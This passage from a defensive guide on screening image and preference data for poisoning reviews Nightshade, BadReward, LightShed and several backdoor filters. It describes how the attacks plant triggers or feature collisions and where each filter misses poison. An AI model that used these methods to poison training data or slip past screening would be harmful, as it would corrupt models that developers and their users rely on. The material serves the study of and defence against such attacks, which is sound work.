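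The next table shows how many clean images a curator would wrongly flag to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. It covers two image networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The last column uses plain distance to the *k*th neighbour instead of the ratio.

| Attack | ResNet-50, density ratio | Vision transformer, density ratio | Vision transformer, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.25% | 22.91% | 6.23% |
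| Warp | 0.30% | 22.06% | 4.83% |
| Blended overlay | 0.03% | 62.72% | 0.07% |
| One chosen test image, no trigger | 0.06% | 5.72% | 6.10% |
| Three triggers, several target classes | 4.36% | 56.07% | 68.86% |
| Patch with accurate captions (clean-label) | 11.23% | 79.08% | 84.17% |

On ResNet-50, the detector was very accurate against four of the six attacks. It was much less accurate on the transformer, where plain distance, though thought to be cruder, often did better. Huang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data with ResNet-50 and then training whatever network the curator wants. This is sensible, since the choice of detector doesn't restrict the final model.

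Even a false positive rate of 0.25% produces many false alarms in a large collection. With 230 poisoned images among 2.3 million, the detector would catch about 219 and wrongly flag about 5,750, a precision of just under 4%. But a person could check all the flagged images in about five hours, compared with more than 1,900 hours for the whole set.

The clean-label patch attack is the most worrying case, because it succeeded 95% of the time on ResNet-50 and the detector was least accurate there. It succeeded only 19% of the time on the transformer.

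Older detectors were less reliable. One that flags images with unusually low training loss had to flag over 99% of the clean images to catch 95% of the images with the patch. Another, Cognitive Distillation, looks for the smallest part of an image that gives the same output. It worked almost perfectly on the overlay but performed close to chance on the clean-label attack.

The density detectors take about 15 minutes to score the 2.3 million images on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 hours for the loss-based detector and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. These times don't include training the CLIP model that supplies the features. Training takes about 100 processor-hours, so a curator without a suitable model would need roughly another day on the same four processors.

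### Removing a tenth of the collection

Huang and colleagues also scored images with a variant of the density ratio that adjusts for how many directions the nearby images spread in, removed the 10% with the highest scores, and trained again from scratch. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and the clean-label version's fell from 95% to 0%. Removal worked least well against the attack with three triggers and several target classes, which still succeeded 15% of the time, and a colour-filter trigger, which succeeded 9.6% of the time.

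In the patch test, this meant deleting about 230,000 images to remove about 230 poisoned ones. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%, and for some other attacks it rose slightly. Removing 1% of the images was enough to stop the patch attack, and 5% was enough for the other triggers tested. Many of the deleted clean images were probably of little use, because web collections contain a lot of junk. However, these models were weak to begin with, so a much better model might lose more accuracy.

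A curator also has to choose *k* without knowing the poison rate. With *k* set to 16, the density ratio separated patched images from clean ones almost perfectly up to a poison rate of 5%. At 10%, the chance that a random poisoned image scored higher than a random clean one fell to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Increasing *k* to 256 raised that chance to 99.99%. An attacker is unlikely to control a tenth of a web collection, but could control that much of a small one.

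Huang and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who controlled the training and penalised high outlier scores on poisoned images. The poisoned images became even easier to detect. They conclude that evasion would be computationally infeasible, since an attacker would have to allow for every possible batch, but one failed attempt is limited support for such a strong conclusion. An attacker who only supplies images might vary the triggers and captions so that the poisoned images scatter among clean ones, as Qi and colleagues did with ordinary classifiers.

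### 798 birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on the original Conceptual Captions and found a problem that nobody is known to have planted. Some of the highest-scoring images were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing pictures. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". This caption appeared 798 times, on about 0.03% of the dataset, which is three times the poison rate that was enough for the patch attack.

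Even a group of 798 similar pictures is sparse in a random batch of 2,048, which contains only 0.7 of them on average. Each one therefore usually has few or no others near it.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the cakes acted as a backdoor by searching for a pattern that would pull any picture's features towards those of the caption. The pattern they found for their own model worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images. Another, for a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger version of Conceptual Captions, worked on 98.92%. As a control, they ran the same search for "a photo of great white shark", and the resulting patterns worked only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time.

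The comparison supports their view that both models had learned an accidental backdoor, but it isn't quite fair. The search for the cake pattern started from a picture of a birthday cake, while the shark search started from random values. The shark search might have done better if it had started from a picture of a real shark.

Whether or not the cakes count as a backdoor, counting identical captions would also have drawn a curator's attention to these images, and it takes almost no computing. It would not help against an attacker who varied the wording.

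### How Nightshade changes what a generator draws

Poisoning can also make an image generator produce the wrong subject. In Shan and colleagues' example, a user asks a poisoned generator for a dog and gets a cat. The prompt doesn't need a trigger, because the generator has learned to associate the word "dog" with cats.

A training set of hundreds of millions of images can still be poisoned in this way, because the poisoned images mainly compete with pictures of the same concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions, and over 92% of the concepts each appear in less than 0.04%.

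The simplest attack gives pictures of cats captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues found that it needed 500 to 1,000 images and that a caption-match filter caught most of them. Nightshade instead alters real pictures of dogs that have accurate captions. It looks for a change *δ* to a picture *x* that minimises

*D*(*F*(*x* + *δ*), *F*(*a*)), subject to ‖*δ*‖ < *p*,

where *a* is a picture of a cat, *F* is the feature extractor of an image generator, *D* is the distance between features and *p* is a limit on visible change.

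Nightshade's objective is a form of feature collision. Shafahi and colleagues balanced matching features against the squared change in the pixels, while Nightshade limits visible change, measured by a neural-network score meant to reflect how different two images look to people. This score may be lower for a change among leaves or fur than for the same change in a clear sky.

With 50 altered images, Nightshade succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time on all four generators tested. The effect spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also damaged "puppy" and "husky". When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in one generator with 100 images each, the generator did badly even on prompts they had not targeted.

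The numbers are small partly because the training sets were small. Three of the generators received only 100,000 new images, and the fourth trained on a million. Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the number of clean images of related concepts, at about 2% on average. If that ratio held for all of LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "dog" would take at least 12,000 images, since the dataset has about 600,000 images for that word, not counting related concepts. One artist is unlikely to supply that many, but a large group might, and rarer concepts would take far fewer.

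### Loss filters, caption matching and new captions

Shan and colleagues tested several defences with 300 poisoned images per concept. The detectors in the table could flag up to 10% of the clean images.

| Defence | Poisoned images caught | Drop in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Remove images with high training loss | 47% | Under 5% |
| Remove images that don't match their captions | 47% | Under 4% |
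| Remove images with unusual training gradients | Under 32% | Not reported |
| Replace all captions with automatic ones | Does not flag images | Under 6% |

The loss filter measures a clean model's loss on each image and its caption. It caught 141 of the 300 poisoned images, but the other 159 were enough for the attack to succeed. Many clean web images also have a high loss, because they are unusual or their captions are poor.

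The caption-match filter caught 89% of the images in the simpler attack, which used false captions. It did much worse on Nightshade because its feature extractor differs from the generator's. Caption-matching models mainly encode what a picture shows, whereas a generator's extractor also has to preserve fine detail. An altered image of a dog can therefore have features near a cat's in the generator while the caption-match model still matches it to "dog". Automatic captioning failed for much the same reason, since the new captions usually still mentioned the dog.

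These detectors did better than random flagging, which would catch 10% of poisoned images. But the reported precisions, 73% for the loss filter and 63% for caption matching, depend on test sets with a far larger share of poisoned images than most collections have. In a collection of 100,000 images with 300 poisoned, the loss filter would also flag about 10,000 clean images, so its precision would be about 1.4%.

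A curator could also watch for a sudden rise in captions that mention a particular concept. Shan and colleagues found this unreliable because the counts vary widely from sample to sample. Between two random samples of 500,000 images from the same collection, more than 19% of the concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 poisoned images changed the frequency of most targeted concepts by less than 30%.

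The team that designed the attack ran all of these tests. The tests left open whether a caption-match model trained for the purpose would do better. In the team's user study, 185 people rated the pictures that the generators produced, so the study is not evidence that people can't see the changes in the training images.

### Protection for artists, contamination for curators

Shan and colleagues offer Nightshade as a way for artists and companies to protect their work. A website can ask automated collectors to stay away, and an artist can join an opt-out list, but compliance is voluntary and outsiders can't reliably check it. Nightshade is meant to make ignoring those requests expensive. It has been popular with artists, with 250,000 downloads in the first five days.

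The team had earlier released Glaze, which makes it harder to copy an artist's style by training a generator on 10 to 20 of that artist's pictures. Glaze assumes that most of those pictures are protected. Nightshade is meant to work when altered images are a small minority of the training data, and to affect everyone who uses the resulting generator.

The breadth of Nightshade's effects is the main reason to regard it as contamination. It can harm a generator's users, who may have had no part in how the developer collected the images. The damage can also extend to prompts for other artists' work, as when poisoning "fantasy art" changed the output for "a painting by Michael Whelan". A curator who respects every opt-out may still collect Nightshade images that someone has copied to another site without mentioning the alteration.

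The two views lead to the same action if the curator leaves the images out, because the artist's work isn't used for training and the generator learns nothing false from it. Shan and colleagues argue that even if developers could detect Nightshade efficiently, it would still work as a "do-not-train" signal. The views conflict when a developer removes the alteration and trains on the picture anyway.

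### LightShed: learning the alteration from the tool itself

Anyone can download Nightshade and Glaze, so researchers can produce as many altered images as they need to train a detector. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) uses such images to train a method that detects the alterations and then removes them. Each altered training image is paired with its original, so the method can learn exactly what the tool changed.

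Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe the procedure as follows.

1. Train a network to take an altered picture, ignore what the picture shows, and output only the alteration.
2. Run a suspect picture through the network to get an estimate of any alteration.
3. Calculate the entropy of that estimate, a measure of how varied its values are.
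4. If the entropy is above a threshold, flag the picture.
5. Subtract the estimated alteration to recover something close to the original.

The entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of pixels with the *i*th value. If the network detects nothing and outputs 0 for every pixel, the entropy is 0. If half the pixels are 0, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are −1, the entropy is 1.5 bits. A threshold between 0 and 1.5 bits would separate the pictures.

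Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. The detectors that Shan and colleagues tried had caught at most 47% while flagging 10% of the clean images. LightShed also worked on Glaze and other protection tools, and a single trained model could recognise alterations from different tools.

A false-alarm rate of zero in a test doesn't guarantee zero on a web collection. If a detector flagged none of 10,000 clean images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, which would mean about 180,000 false flags in a collection of 600 million images. Losing those images would be trivial for a curator who only wanted to leave flagged images out.

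A more important limitation is that LightShed learns from examples of known tools, so it offers little assurance against an attacker who keeps a tool private. There is also no reason to expect it to flag a picture of a cat with a caption about dogs. A new version of Nightshade might require new training examples. According to the LightShed project page, the team shares the code only on request and only for research, so curators can't simply download the detector.

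According to the same page, Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded over 8.8 million times in total, so many artists may be relying on protection that a developer can remove. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes it as "only a false sense of protection". In a University of Cambridge account, Foerster says that artists need to know they are still at risk and calls for collaboration on better tools.

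Removing an alteration may not require a purpose-built detector. *LightShed* needs examples from each tool, but *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that generally available models that turn one image into another can also defeat such protection. A curator who ran every image through such a model would not have to identify the altered ones, though this could also change legitimate detail in the clean images.

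### Why the alterations follow a pattern

Martin and colleagues examined why a trained model so easily detects changes that people can hardly see. They compared altered and unaltered pictures in a detector's feature space, covered parts of the pictures to see which areas mattered, and analysed the frequencies in the alterations.

They found that the changes Glaze and Nightshade make to a picture have low entropy and depend closely on its content, unlike random noise. In feature space, altered pictures stay grouped by what they show, but the tool leaves a further pattern within those groups. A detector can learn this smaller pattern even though the picture's overall position has hardly changed.

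The frequencies that the tools change also depend on the picture. If a picture contains mostly vertical and horizontal edges, much of its frequency content lies along those two directions, and the tools concentrate their changes there. This may help hide the changes from a person, because they blend with existing edges. It also makes them regular enough for a network to learn.

Martin and colleagues found that applying two tools for protecting artists' work in sequence made the alterations easier to detect. They also describe earlier work on removing protection by adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with a model that cleans up the noise. This method worked better on flat, lightly textured artwork than on heavily textured pictures, which suggests that a curator should test a detector separately on different styles.

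Their results suggest ways to make the alterations harder to find, such as making them less regular or spreading them unevenly over the picture. But a more random change may also move the features less effectively in a chosen direction, as the earlier comparison with random noise illustrated. It is unclear how much protection a tool would lose by evading detection.

### Poisoned preference pairs

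Developers often train a generator further on people's preferences. Someone sees two pictures made from the same prompt and chooses the better one. The developer can use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new pictures, and then train the generator to get high scores. The developer can also train the generator directly on the choices.

This later training can weaken earlier poisoning. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned a generator to draw Donald Trump when asked for a joker, and further training on clean preferences gradually reduced the effect. Their attack, BadReward, therefore poisons the preferences instead.

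In one test, the attacker tries to make a generator draw strawberries whenever someone asks for fruit. Each poisoned pair contains a good picture of some other fruit and a visibly worse one. The attacker has used feature collision to make the good picture's features match those of strawberries. People choose the good picture because it looks better, and the reward model learns to prefer strawberries. Their choice reflects what they really prefer, so checking it again won't expose the poison.

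With 2% of the preference data poisoned, the attack made the chosen concept appear in up to 96.88% of pictures. It failed almost completely in one case, where the generator could hardly draw the intended style even before the attack.

Duan and colleagues tested six ways of scoring the pairs. Ranking accuracy in the table is the chance that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

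| What the detector treats as suspicious | Ranking accuracy | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen picture far from the average (Mahalanobis distance) | 80.8% | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Unusual difference between the two pictures (Mahalanobis distance) | 52.9% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Chosen picture easy to isolate from the rest (isolation forest) | 41.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
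| Difference easy to isolate (isolation forest) | 38.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward for the chosen picture | 65.7% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Small reward gap between the pictures | 67.0% | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The two detectors that use a reward model trained on clean data caught at most 8.6% of the poison at a 5% false-alarm rate, while flagging pairs at random would have caught 5%. Duan and colleagues expected the altered pictures to get low rewards because their features belong to a concept that the prompt doesn't mention. But a picture of strawberries fits a prompt for fruit, and the clean reward models showed little preference either way for most of the six concepts tested, so a low reward was unlikely to be a strong sign of poisoning.

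Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features are from the average relative to how much clean pictures vary in that direction, did best. It still missed more than three-quarters of the poisoned pictures, and if 2% of all pictures were poisoned, only about 9% of those it flagged would be. Duan and colleagues warn that the detector may look better than it is because different generators made the poisoned and clean pictures.

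Duan and colleagues did not test some promising filters. They left out spectral signatures and robust-covariance scoring, the method behind SPECTRE, on the grounds that both assume poisoned images have wrong labels. Yet SPECTRE caught all 125 clean-label poisoned images in one of Hayase and colleagues' tests. It might do worse here, because the feature extractor is frozen and never trains on the poison. Another untried check is to compare each image's features in two unrelated extractors, since an alteration that makes an image's features match those of strawberries in one may not do so in the other.

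Three annotators examined 120 altered pairs and rarely noticed anything wrong. In their combined verdict, they flagged one pair (0.83%), while individually they flagged between one and nine. They preferred the altered picture in 91.67% of the pairs, as the attacker intended. Duan and colleagues call this limited evidence because the study was small.

They also tested two safety filters on the finished generator's output. One cut the share of pictures showing blood from 62.11% to 3.91%, but it rejected three-quarters of all the pictures in that test. Neither filter had much effect on the other five concepts, such as strawberries or bald chief executives, because those pictures are not unsafe in themselves. A developer would be more likely to notice such a change by comparing how often ordinary prompts produce particular features before and after the preference training.

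## Setting thresholds and testing a screening process

No single check catches every kind of poisoned image, so a curator will usually want to run several. The order matters because some checks use the output of earlier ones and one check can interfere with another.

### A working order

| Step | What it needs | What it gives later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source records and duplicates | The original files and where each one came from | A supplier and batch for every image, and groups of near-identical images |
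| 2. Label checks | A classifier trained on trusted images | Images whose labels look wrong |
| 3. Image-level filters | Trusted images of the same kind | Images with unusual pixel patterns |
| 4. Feature-level filters | A model trained on the whole suspect collection | An outlier score for each image within its class |
| 5. Human review | The flags, the reason for each, and other images from the same class and supplier | A decision on each flagged image |
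| 6. Retraining | A final list of images to keep | A new model to test |

Screening starts with the source records because they are hard to reconstruct once someone has merged and renamed the files. Looking for duplicates takes little effort and can already expose some poisoned images. If the same photograph appears under two labels, at least one label is wrong, and if a copy differs slightly from a public original, a difference image will show what changed. The image-level filters should run on the files as received, since resizing or recompressing a picture can weaken the patterns they look for.

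Until the review is over, it is better to mark suspicious images than to delete them, because feature filters often need a fair number of poisoned images to find any. In Hayase and colleagues' tests with a one-pixel trigger, spectral signatures stopped the attack with 500 poisoned images but not with 250. If a label check had already deleted half of the 500, the feature filter might have missed the rest. The neighbour filter is an exception to the fourth row because it is probably safer with a feature extractor that was not trained on the suspect images.

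Reviewers can settle doubts about labels, but they shouldn't be able to clear an image that a filter flagged for its pixels or features.

### Thresholds without a known poison rate

Most filters give each image a score, and the curator has to choose the score above which images are removed. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE avoid this choice by removing 1.5 times as many images as the curator expects to be poisoned. If she expects 150 and there are 500, SPECTRE removes 225 images and leaves at least 275 poisoned ones. Qi and colleagues set this number from the true poison rate, so their results don't show how much a wrong estimate weakens the filtering.

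An alternative is to choose the false-alarm rate, which requires only clean images. The curator scores *n* trusted images, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score in position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up,

as the cutoff, where *α* is the false-alarm rate she can accept. With 1,000 trusted images and *α* = 1%, *k* is 991, so nine trusted images score above the cutoff. A new clean image then has a chance of about 1% of scoring above it too. This method is called conformal prediction. It can't set a very low rate from a small sample, and a rate of 0.2% takes at least 499 trusted images.

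The guarantee holds only if the trusted images resemble the clean images in the collection and the model treats both the same way. If the model has trained on the collection but not on the trusted images, scores from the two sets may not be comparable. The trusted images also have to be clean, since one poisoned image among 100 was enough to ruin the frequency detector that Zeng and colleagues tested.

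*RPP* (2026) uses conformal prediction for imbalanced datasets, in which some classes are much larger than others. For the same score, its threshold was around 0.5 on balanced data but around 0.001 on highly imbalanced data. Copying a threshold from a paper is therefore risky, even when the filter is identical.

The curator can also use a known false-alarm rate to estimate how many flags to expect. At 1%, a clean collection of 50,000 images should produce about 500. If the filter flags 900, the extra 400 need an explanation, which may be harmless, such as a kind of picture missing from the trusted set. A count of 600 would be weak evidence of a problem, because only nine trusted images exceed the cutoff, so the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%.

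Setting the threshold this way determines how many clean images the filter will flag, but not how much poison it will catch. The flagged images add up when there are several filters. Three filters that each flag 1% of clean images could together flag up to 1,500, which would take 75 minutes to review at three seconds per image. A sensible starting point is to decide how many images people can review and divide that number among the filters.

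### What the filter leaves behind

Suppose a collection of 50,000 images contains 150 poisoned ones. The table applies SPECTRE's rates against the ordinary and disguised overlay attacks on CIFAR-10.

| | Ordinary overlay | Disguised overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96.4% | 6.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Poisoned images removed | 145 | 10 |
| Clean images removed | 100 | 249 |
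| Poisoned images left | 5 | 140 |
| Poison rate afterwards | 0.01% | 0.28% |
| Attack success after retraining | 5.7% | 69.0% |

In both cases, the curator sees only that the filter removed about 250 images, so she can't tell whether it removed nearly all the poison or almost none of it.

The number of poisoned images left matters more than the percentage removed, because the model trains on what is left. Removing 96.4% of 5,000 poisoned images would leave 180, more than the example had before filtering. Removing 99% would still leave 50. When Qi and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with only 50 ordinary overlay images and used no filter, the attack succeeded 69.7% of the time.

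The number that is safe to leave depends on the attack. ISSBA failed even though spectral signatures had left about 55 of its images, but the same filter left only about 18 images from the Dynamic attack, which still worked 72.4% of the time. (These are averages over three runs, so a single run may have left many more than 18.)

A curator can roughly estimate how many poisoned images an attack needs to work on her own data by planting different amounts of known poison in copies of the collection and training on each copy without a filter. If a patch attack starts to work at 40 images, a filter that typically leaves 30 poisoned images behind has little margin.

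### Rare images that look like poison

A filter that looks for outliers will also find unusual genuine pictures. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with EPIc, a defence that removes images that affect training differently from any others. One of its datasets contains land birds and water birds, mostly photographed in their usual surroundings. The other contains faces labelled "blond" or "not blond", and few of the blond people are men.

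EPIc removed nearly all the poisoned images, but it also removed rare images, those of water birds on land and blond men, at about the same rate. It removed far fewer of the common kinds of image. To measure the harm, the researchers compared ordinary EPIc with a version forced to keep the rare images. On the faces, accuracy for the worst-served group was 54.8% when EPIc kept the rare images and 40.5% when it didn't. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 93.9% and 94.0%, so a curator who checked only that figure would have missed the drop.

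The loss ranged from 3.2 to 14.3 percentage points across four tests. The smaller losses, on bird images, are uncertain because results varied by several points between runs. But the result for faces is clear, and the same thing could plausibly happen with X-rays from an unusual scanner or images of snow-covered road signs.

A curator who knows which groups are rare can measure the false-alarm rate for each and have a person review the flagged images from those groups instead of deleting them. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also suggest using a trusted set with enough images from each group, though they didn't test this and warn that such images may be hard to collect.

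Giving extra weight to images that a first model gets wrong is also dangerous. Some training methods do this to help rare groups, but those images often include poisoned ones. On the faces, one such method raised a backdoor's success rate to 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped it from giving the poison extra weight. Reweighting should therefore wait until after screening, and even then it could strengthen any poison the filters missed.

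### Combining two filters on chest X-rays

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested whether two old filters work better together. The fused score for an image is

*g* = ½*s* + ½*f*,

where *s* is the percentile rank of its spectral score within its class, from 0 to 1. The flag *f* is 1 if activation clustering puts the image in the smaller of two groups and that group holds at most 35% of the class. Otherwise *f* is 0. An image that clustering flags scores at least 0.5 and any other image scores at most 0.5, so the spectral rank only decides the order among flagged images and among unflagged ones.

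The medical data consisted of 4,708 tiny chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia. The attack put a small white square on pneumonia X-rays and relabelled them "normal". Tamang ran the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10, with five training runs for each poison rate. Ranking accuracy is again the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Data | Poison rate | Spectral ranking accuracy | Clustering detection rate | Fused ranking accuracy |
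|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| X-rays | 5% | 94.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| X-rays | 10% | 89.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 93.4% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 81.1% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 54.5% | 0.0% | 54.5% |

The fused score's large apparent gain over the spectral score on the X-rays seems to come mostly from ranking images by percentile within each class. At a poison rate of 10%, the poisoned images made up 28% of the "normal" class, so even a perfect spectral filter could only place them in the top 28% of that class. Clean pneumonia X-rays fill the same percentiles of their own class, so the best possible ranking accuracy was about 90.0%. The spectral filter reached 89.4%. Clustering alone caught almost all the poison, and Tamang doesn't claim that fusion improved on it.

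Both filters failed on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. The attack added 5,000 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, so half the resulting class was poisoned. Tamang suggests that clustering flagged nothing because neither group was small enough to fall under the 35% limit.

Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method failed, but a likely reason is that its score depends on distance from the class average. When half the class is poisoned, that average lies midway between the two groups, so clean and poisoned images get about the same score. In a class with only 200 clean images, 200 poisoned ones would be enough to cause this, even if they made up less than a tenth of the whole collection.

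The runs without poison are the most useful part of the study for a curator. Clustering flagged nothing in any of the five X-ray runs. On CIFAR-10, it flagged nothing in three runs but flagged 1,731 clean images in the fourth and 1,499 in the fifth, though only the random seed differed between runs. These counts are 34.6% and 30.0% of a 5,000-image class, so each could come from one clean class whose smaller group fell just under the limit. To a curator, that many flagged images in one class would look very much like an attack.

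Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flagged an image only if both filters did. In one X-ray run with 235 poisoned images, clustering caught them all, but the stricter rule caught only 145. The rule required a spectral score in the top 10% of the class, which was 145 images, so it could not have caught more.

The study has a single author and covers small images with one simple, visible trigger. It provides little evidence about faint or disguised poison in full-sized medical scans.

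### Testing on clean data and planted poison

A curator can test a screening process by planting known poison in a copy of the collection and counting how much the process finds. The test needs a copy because any planted image left in the real training set could give the model a backdoor. The real screening must be run separately, without planted images, because they could cause a filter to miss the real poison, especially a filter like SPECTRE that cleans only one class.

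The test should include data with no poison. For this, the curator needs trusted images or a similar dataset from a reliable source, because the suspect collection may contain real poison even if the curator has planted none in it.

One run is not enough to test a screening process. If clustering raises a large false alarm in two out of five clean runs, a single test run has a 60% chance of missing the problem, and three runs still have a 22% chance of all missing it. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times and found that attack success after the defence varied widely for more than half of the defences, while accuracy on clean images was mostly stable.

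Tests should also vary the amount of planted poison, since Tamang's detection rate went from 96% at one poison rate to zero at another. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports false alarms and misses at several thresholds and poison rates. Its miss rate fell sharply once there was enough poison for the attack to work. But filters can also miss poison that does harm. The disguised overlay attack worked well at a poison rate where SPECTRE caught almost nothing.

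After screening, the curator retrains the model and measures both attack success and accuracy on clean images. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a defence called AIBD cut attack success to almost zero at low poison rates. But it also reduced the models' accuracy to below 4%, so the attack failed because the models could no longer classify most images. Running time is also worth recording, since several defences didn't finish within ten hours. Only about 5% of the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed report it.

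Abad and colleagues recommend testing against attacks that are hard to find in different ways. Qi and colleagues' disguised overlay is visible in the image but hard to find in feature space, while warping is hard to see but easier to find in feature space. Simple attacks belong in the test too, because ordinary *BadNets* poison still worked 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 against one clustering defence.

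The hardest test of a filter is poison designed to get past it by an attacker who knows how it works. Researchers considered such an attacker for only about 58% of the defences in the review (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). A curator with no one who can build such an attack can at least plant poisoned images from published attacks on the same type of filter.

If a screening process catches planted poison, that shows only that it catches that kind of poison, in that amount, on that data. SPECTRE's results on the six standard attacks on CIFAR-10 would have satisfied most curators, yet it failed on the disguised ones. Small tests are also imprecise. If a filter catches all 20 planted images, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, even if the images are independent trials. They usually aren't independent, because images with the same trigger train the model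 together and tend to be caught or missed together.

### What to do with flagged images

Quarantine is the best default for flagged images. The curator keeps them out of training but saves the files, along with their sources, scores and the reason for each flag. This takes little storage and lets her restore genuine images later or use confirmed poison as examples for a method such as SAGE. Permanent deletion destroys evidence and makes sense only when there is a separate reason, such as privacy.

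The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to include measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists the start dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

Relabelling is suitable for honest mistakes, such as a cat filed under "dog". It does nothing for clean-label poison, whose labels are already right. It can also backfire when images contain a trigger. If the curator relabels and keeps the poisoned images she finds but misses others, the collection will contain trigger images with both correct and incorrect labels, the mixture that Qi and colleagues used to hide their attacks. The corrected images may weaken the backdoor, but they may also make the remaining poison harder for feature filters to find.

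Tracing flagged images to their suppliers can reveal more than any single flag. Suppose 50 suppliers each provided 1,000 of the 50,000 images in the earlier example, and all 150 poisoned images came from one of them. When SPECTRE works, that supplier has about 147 flagged images and each of the others has about two.

Even the failed filter could be useful here. At a detection rate of 6.9%, the bad supplier would have about 15 flagged images, compared with about five for a typical supplier. If false alarms were random, the chance that any of 50 honest suppliers would reach 15 would be about 1%. The curator could then quarantine the bad supplier's whole batch, which would remove all 150 poisoned images but also 850 clean ones.

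False alarms can cluster around particular suppliers. A supplier who specialises in snowy roads may get many flags for legitimate reasons, so a high count is reason to investigate but doesn't prove poisoning. An attacker can also spread the poison over many accounts, so it is worth checking whether accounts share upload times, file formats or other traces.

### When to change the training instead

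Removing flagged images is a poor choice when the filters fail to catch planted poison or when they mostly flag rare images that the model needs. The curator can then keep the images and train in a way that makes a backdoor less likely to form. Abad and colleagues tested spectral signatures and two such training methods on CIFAR-100. With PDB, the defender plants a harmless backdoor that overrides the attacker's. Trap and Replace tries to confine the attacker's backdoor to part of the network, which the defender then replaces. Each cell shows attack success followed by accuracy on clean images.

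| Poison rate | Spectral signatures | PDB | Trap and Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% / 69.1% | 0.7% / 71.6% | 0.8% / 55.3% |
| 0.5% | 41.4% / 53.6% | 34.3% / 64.6% | 26.7% / 55.2% |
| 1% | 63.5% / 57.9% | 36.7% / 64.8% | 18.1% / 55.2% |
| 5% | 79.6% / 55.0% | 22.0% / 62.2% | 17.9% / 53.3% |
| 20% | 95.3% / 46.5% | 20.7% / 60.5% | 17.5% / 48.4% |

The training methods did much better once 1% or more of the images were poisoned, but neither made the model safe. Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, which may have disadvantaged some of them. The results didn't carry over to the full ImageNet, where PDB failed completely and Trap and Replace reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Meta-Sift was the only defence they tested that worked there, although it had ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100.

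A curator can also repair a model after training. Qi and colleagues tried a method that fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on trusted images and then uses the copy to retrain the original. It cut the success rate of their disguised overlay attack from 76.5% to 9.5% and that of their disguised patch attack from 97.5% to 19.5%, far better than any of the four feature filters. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 81%, so the repair makes most sense when a backdoor would do more harm than misclassifying about one more clean image in ten.
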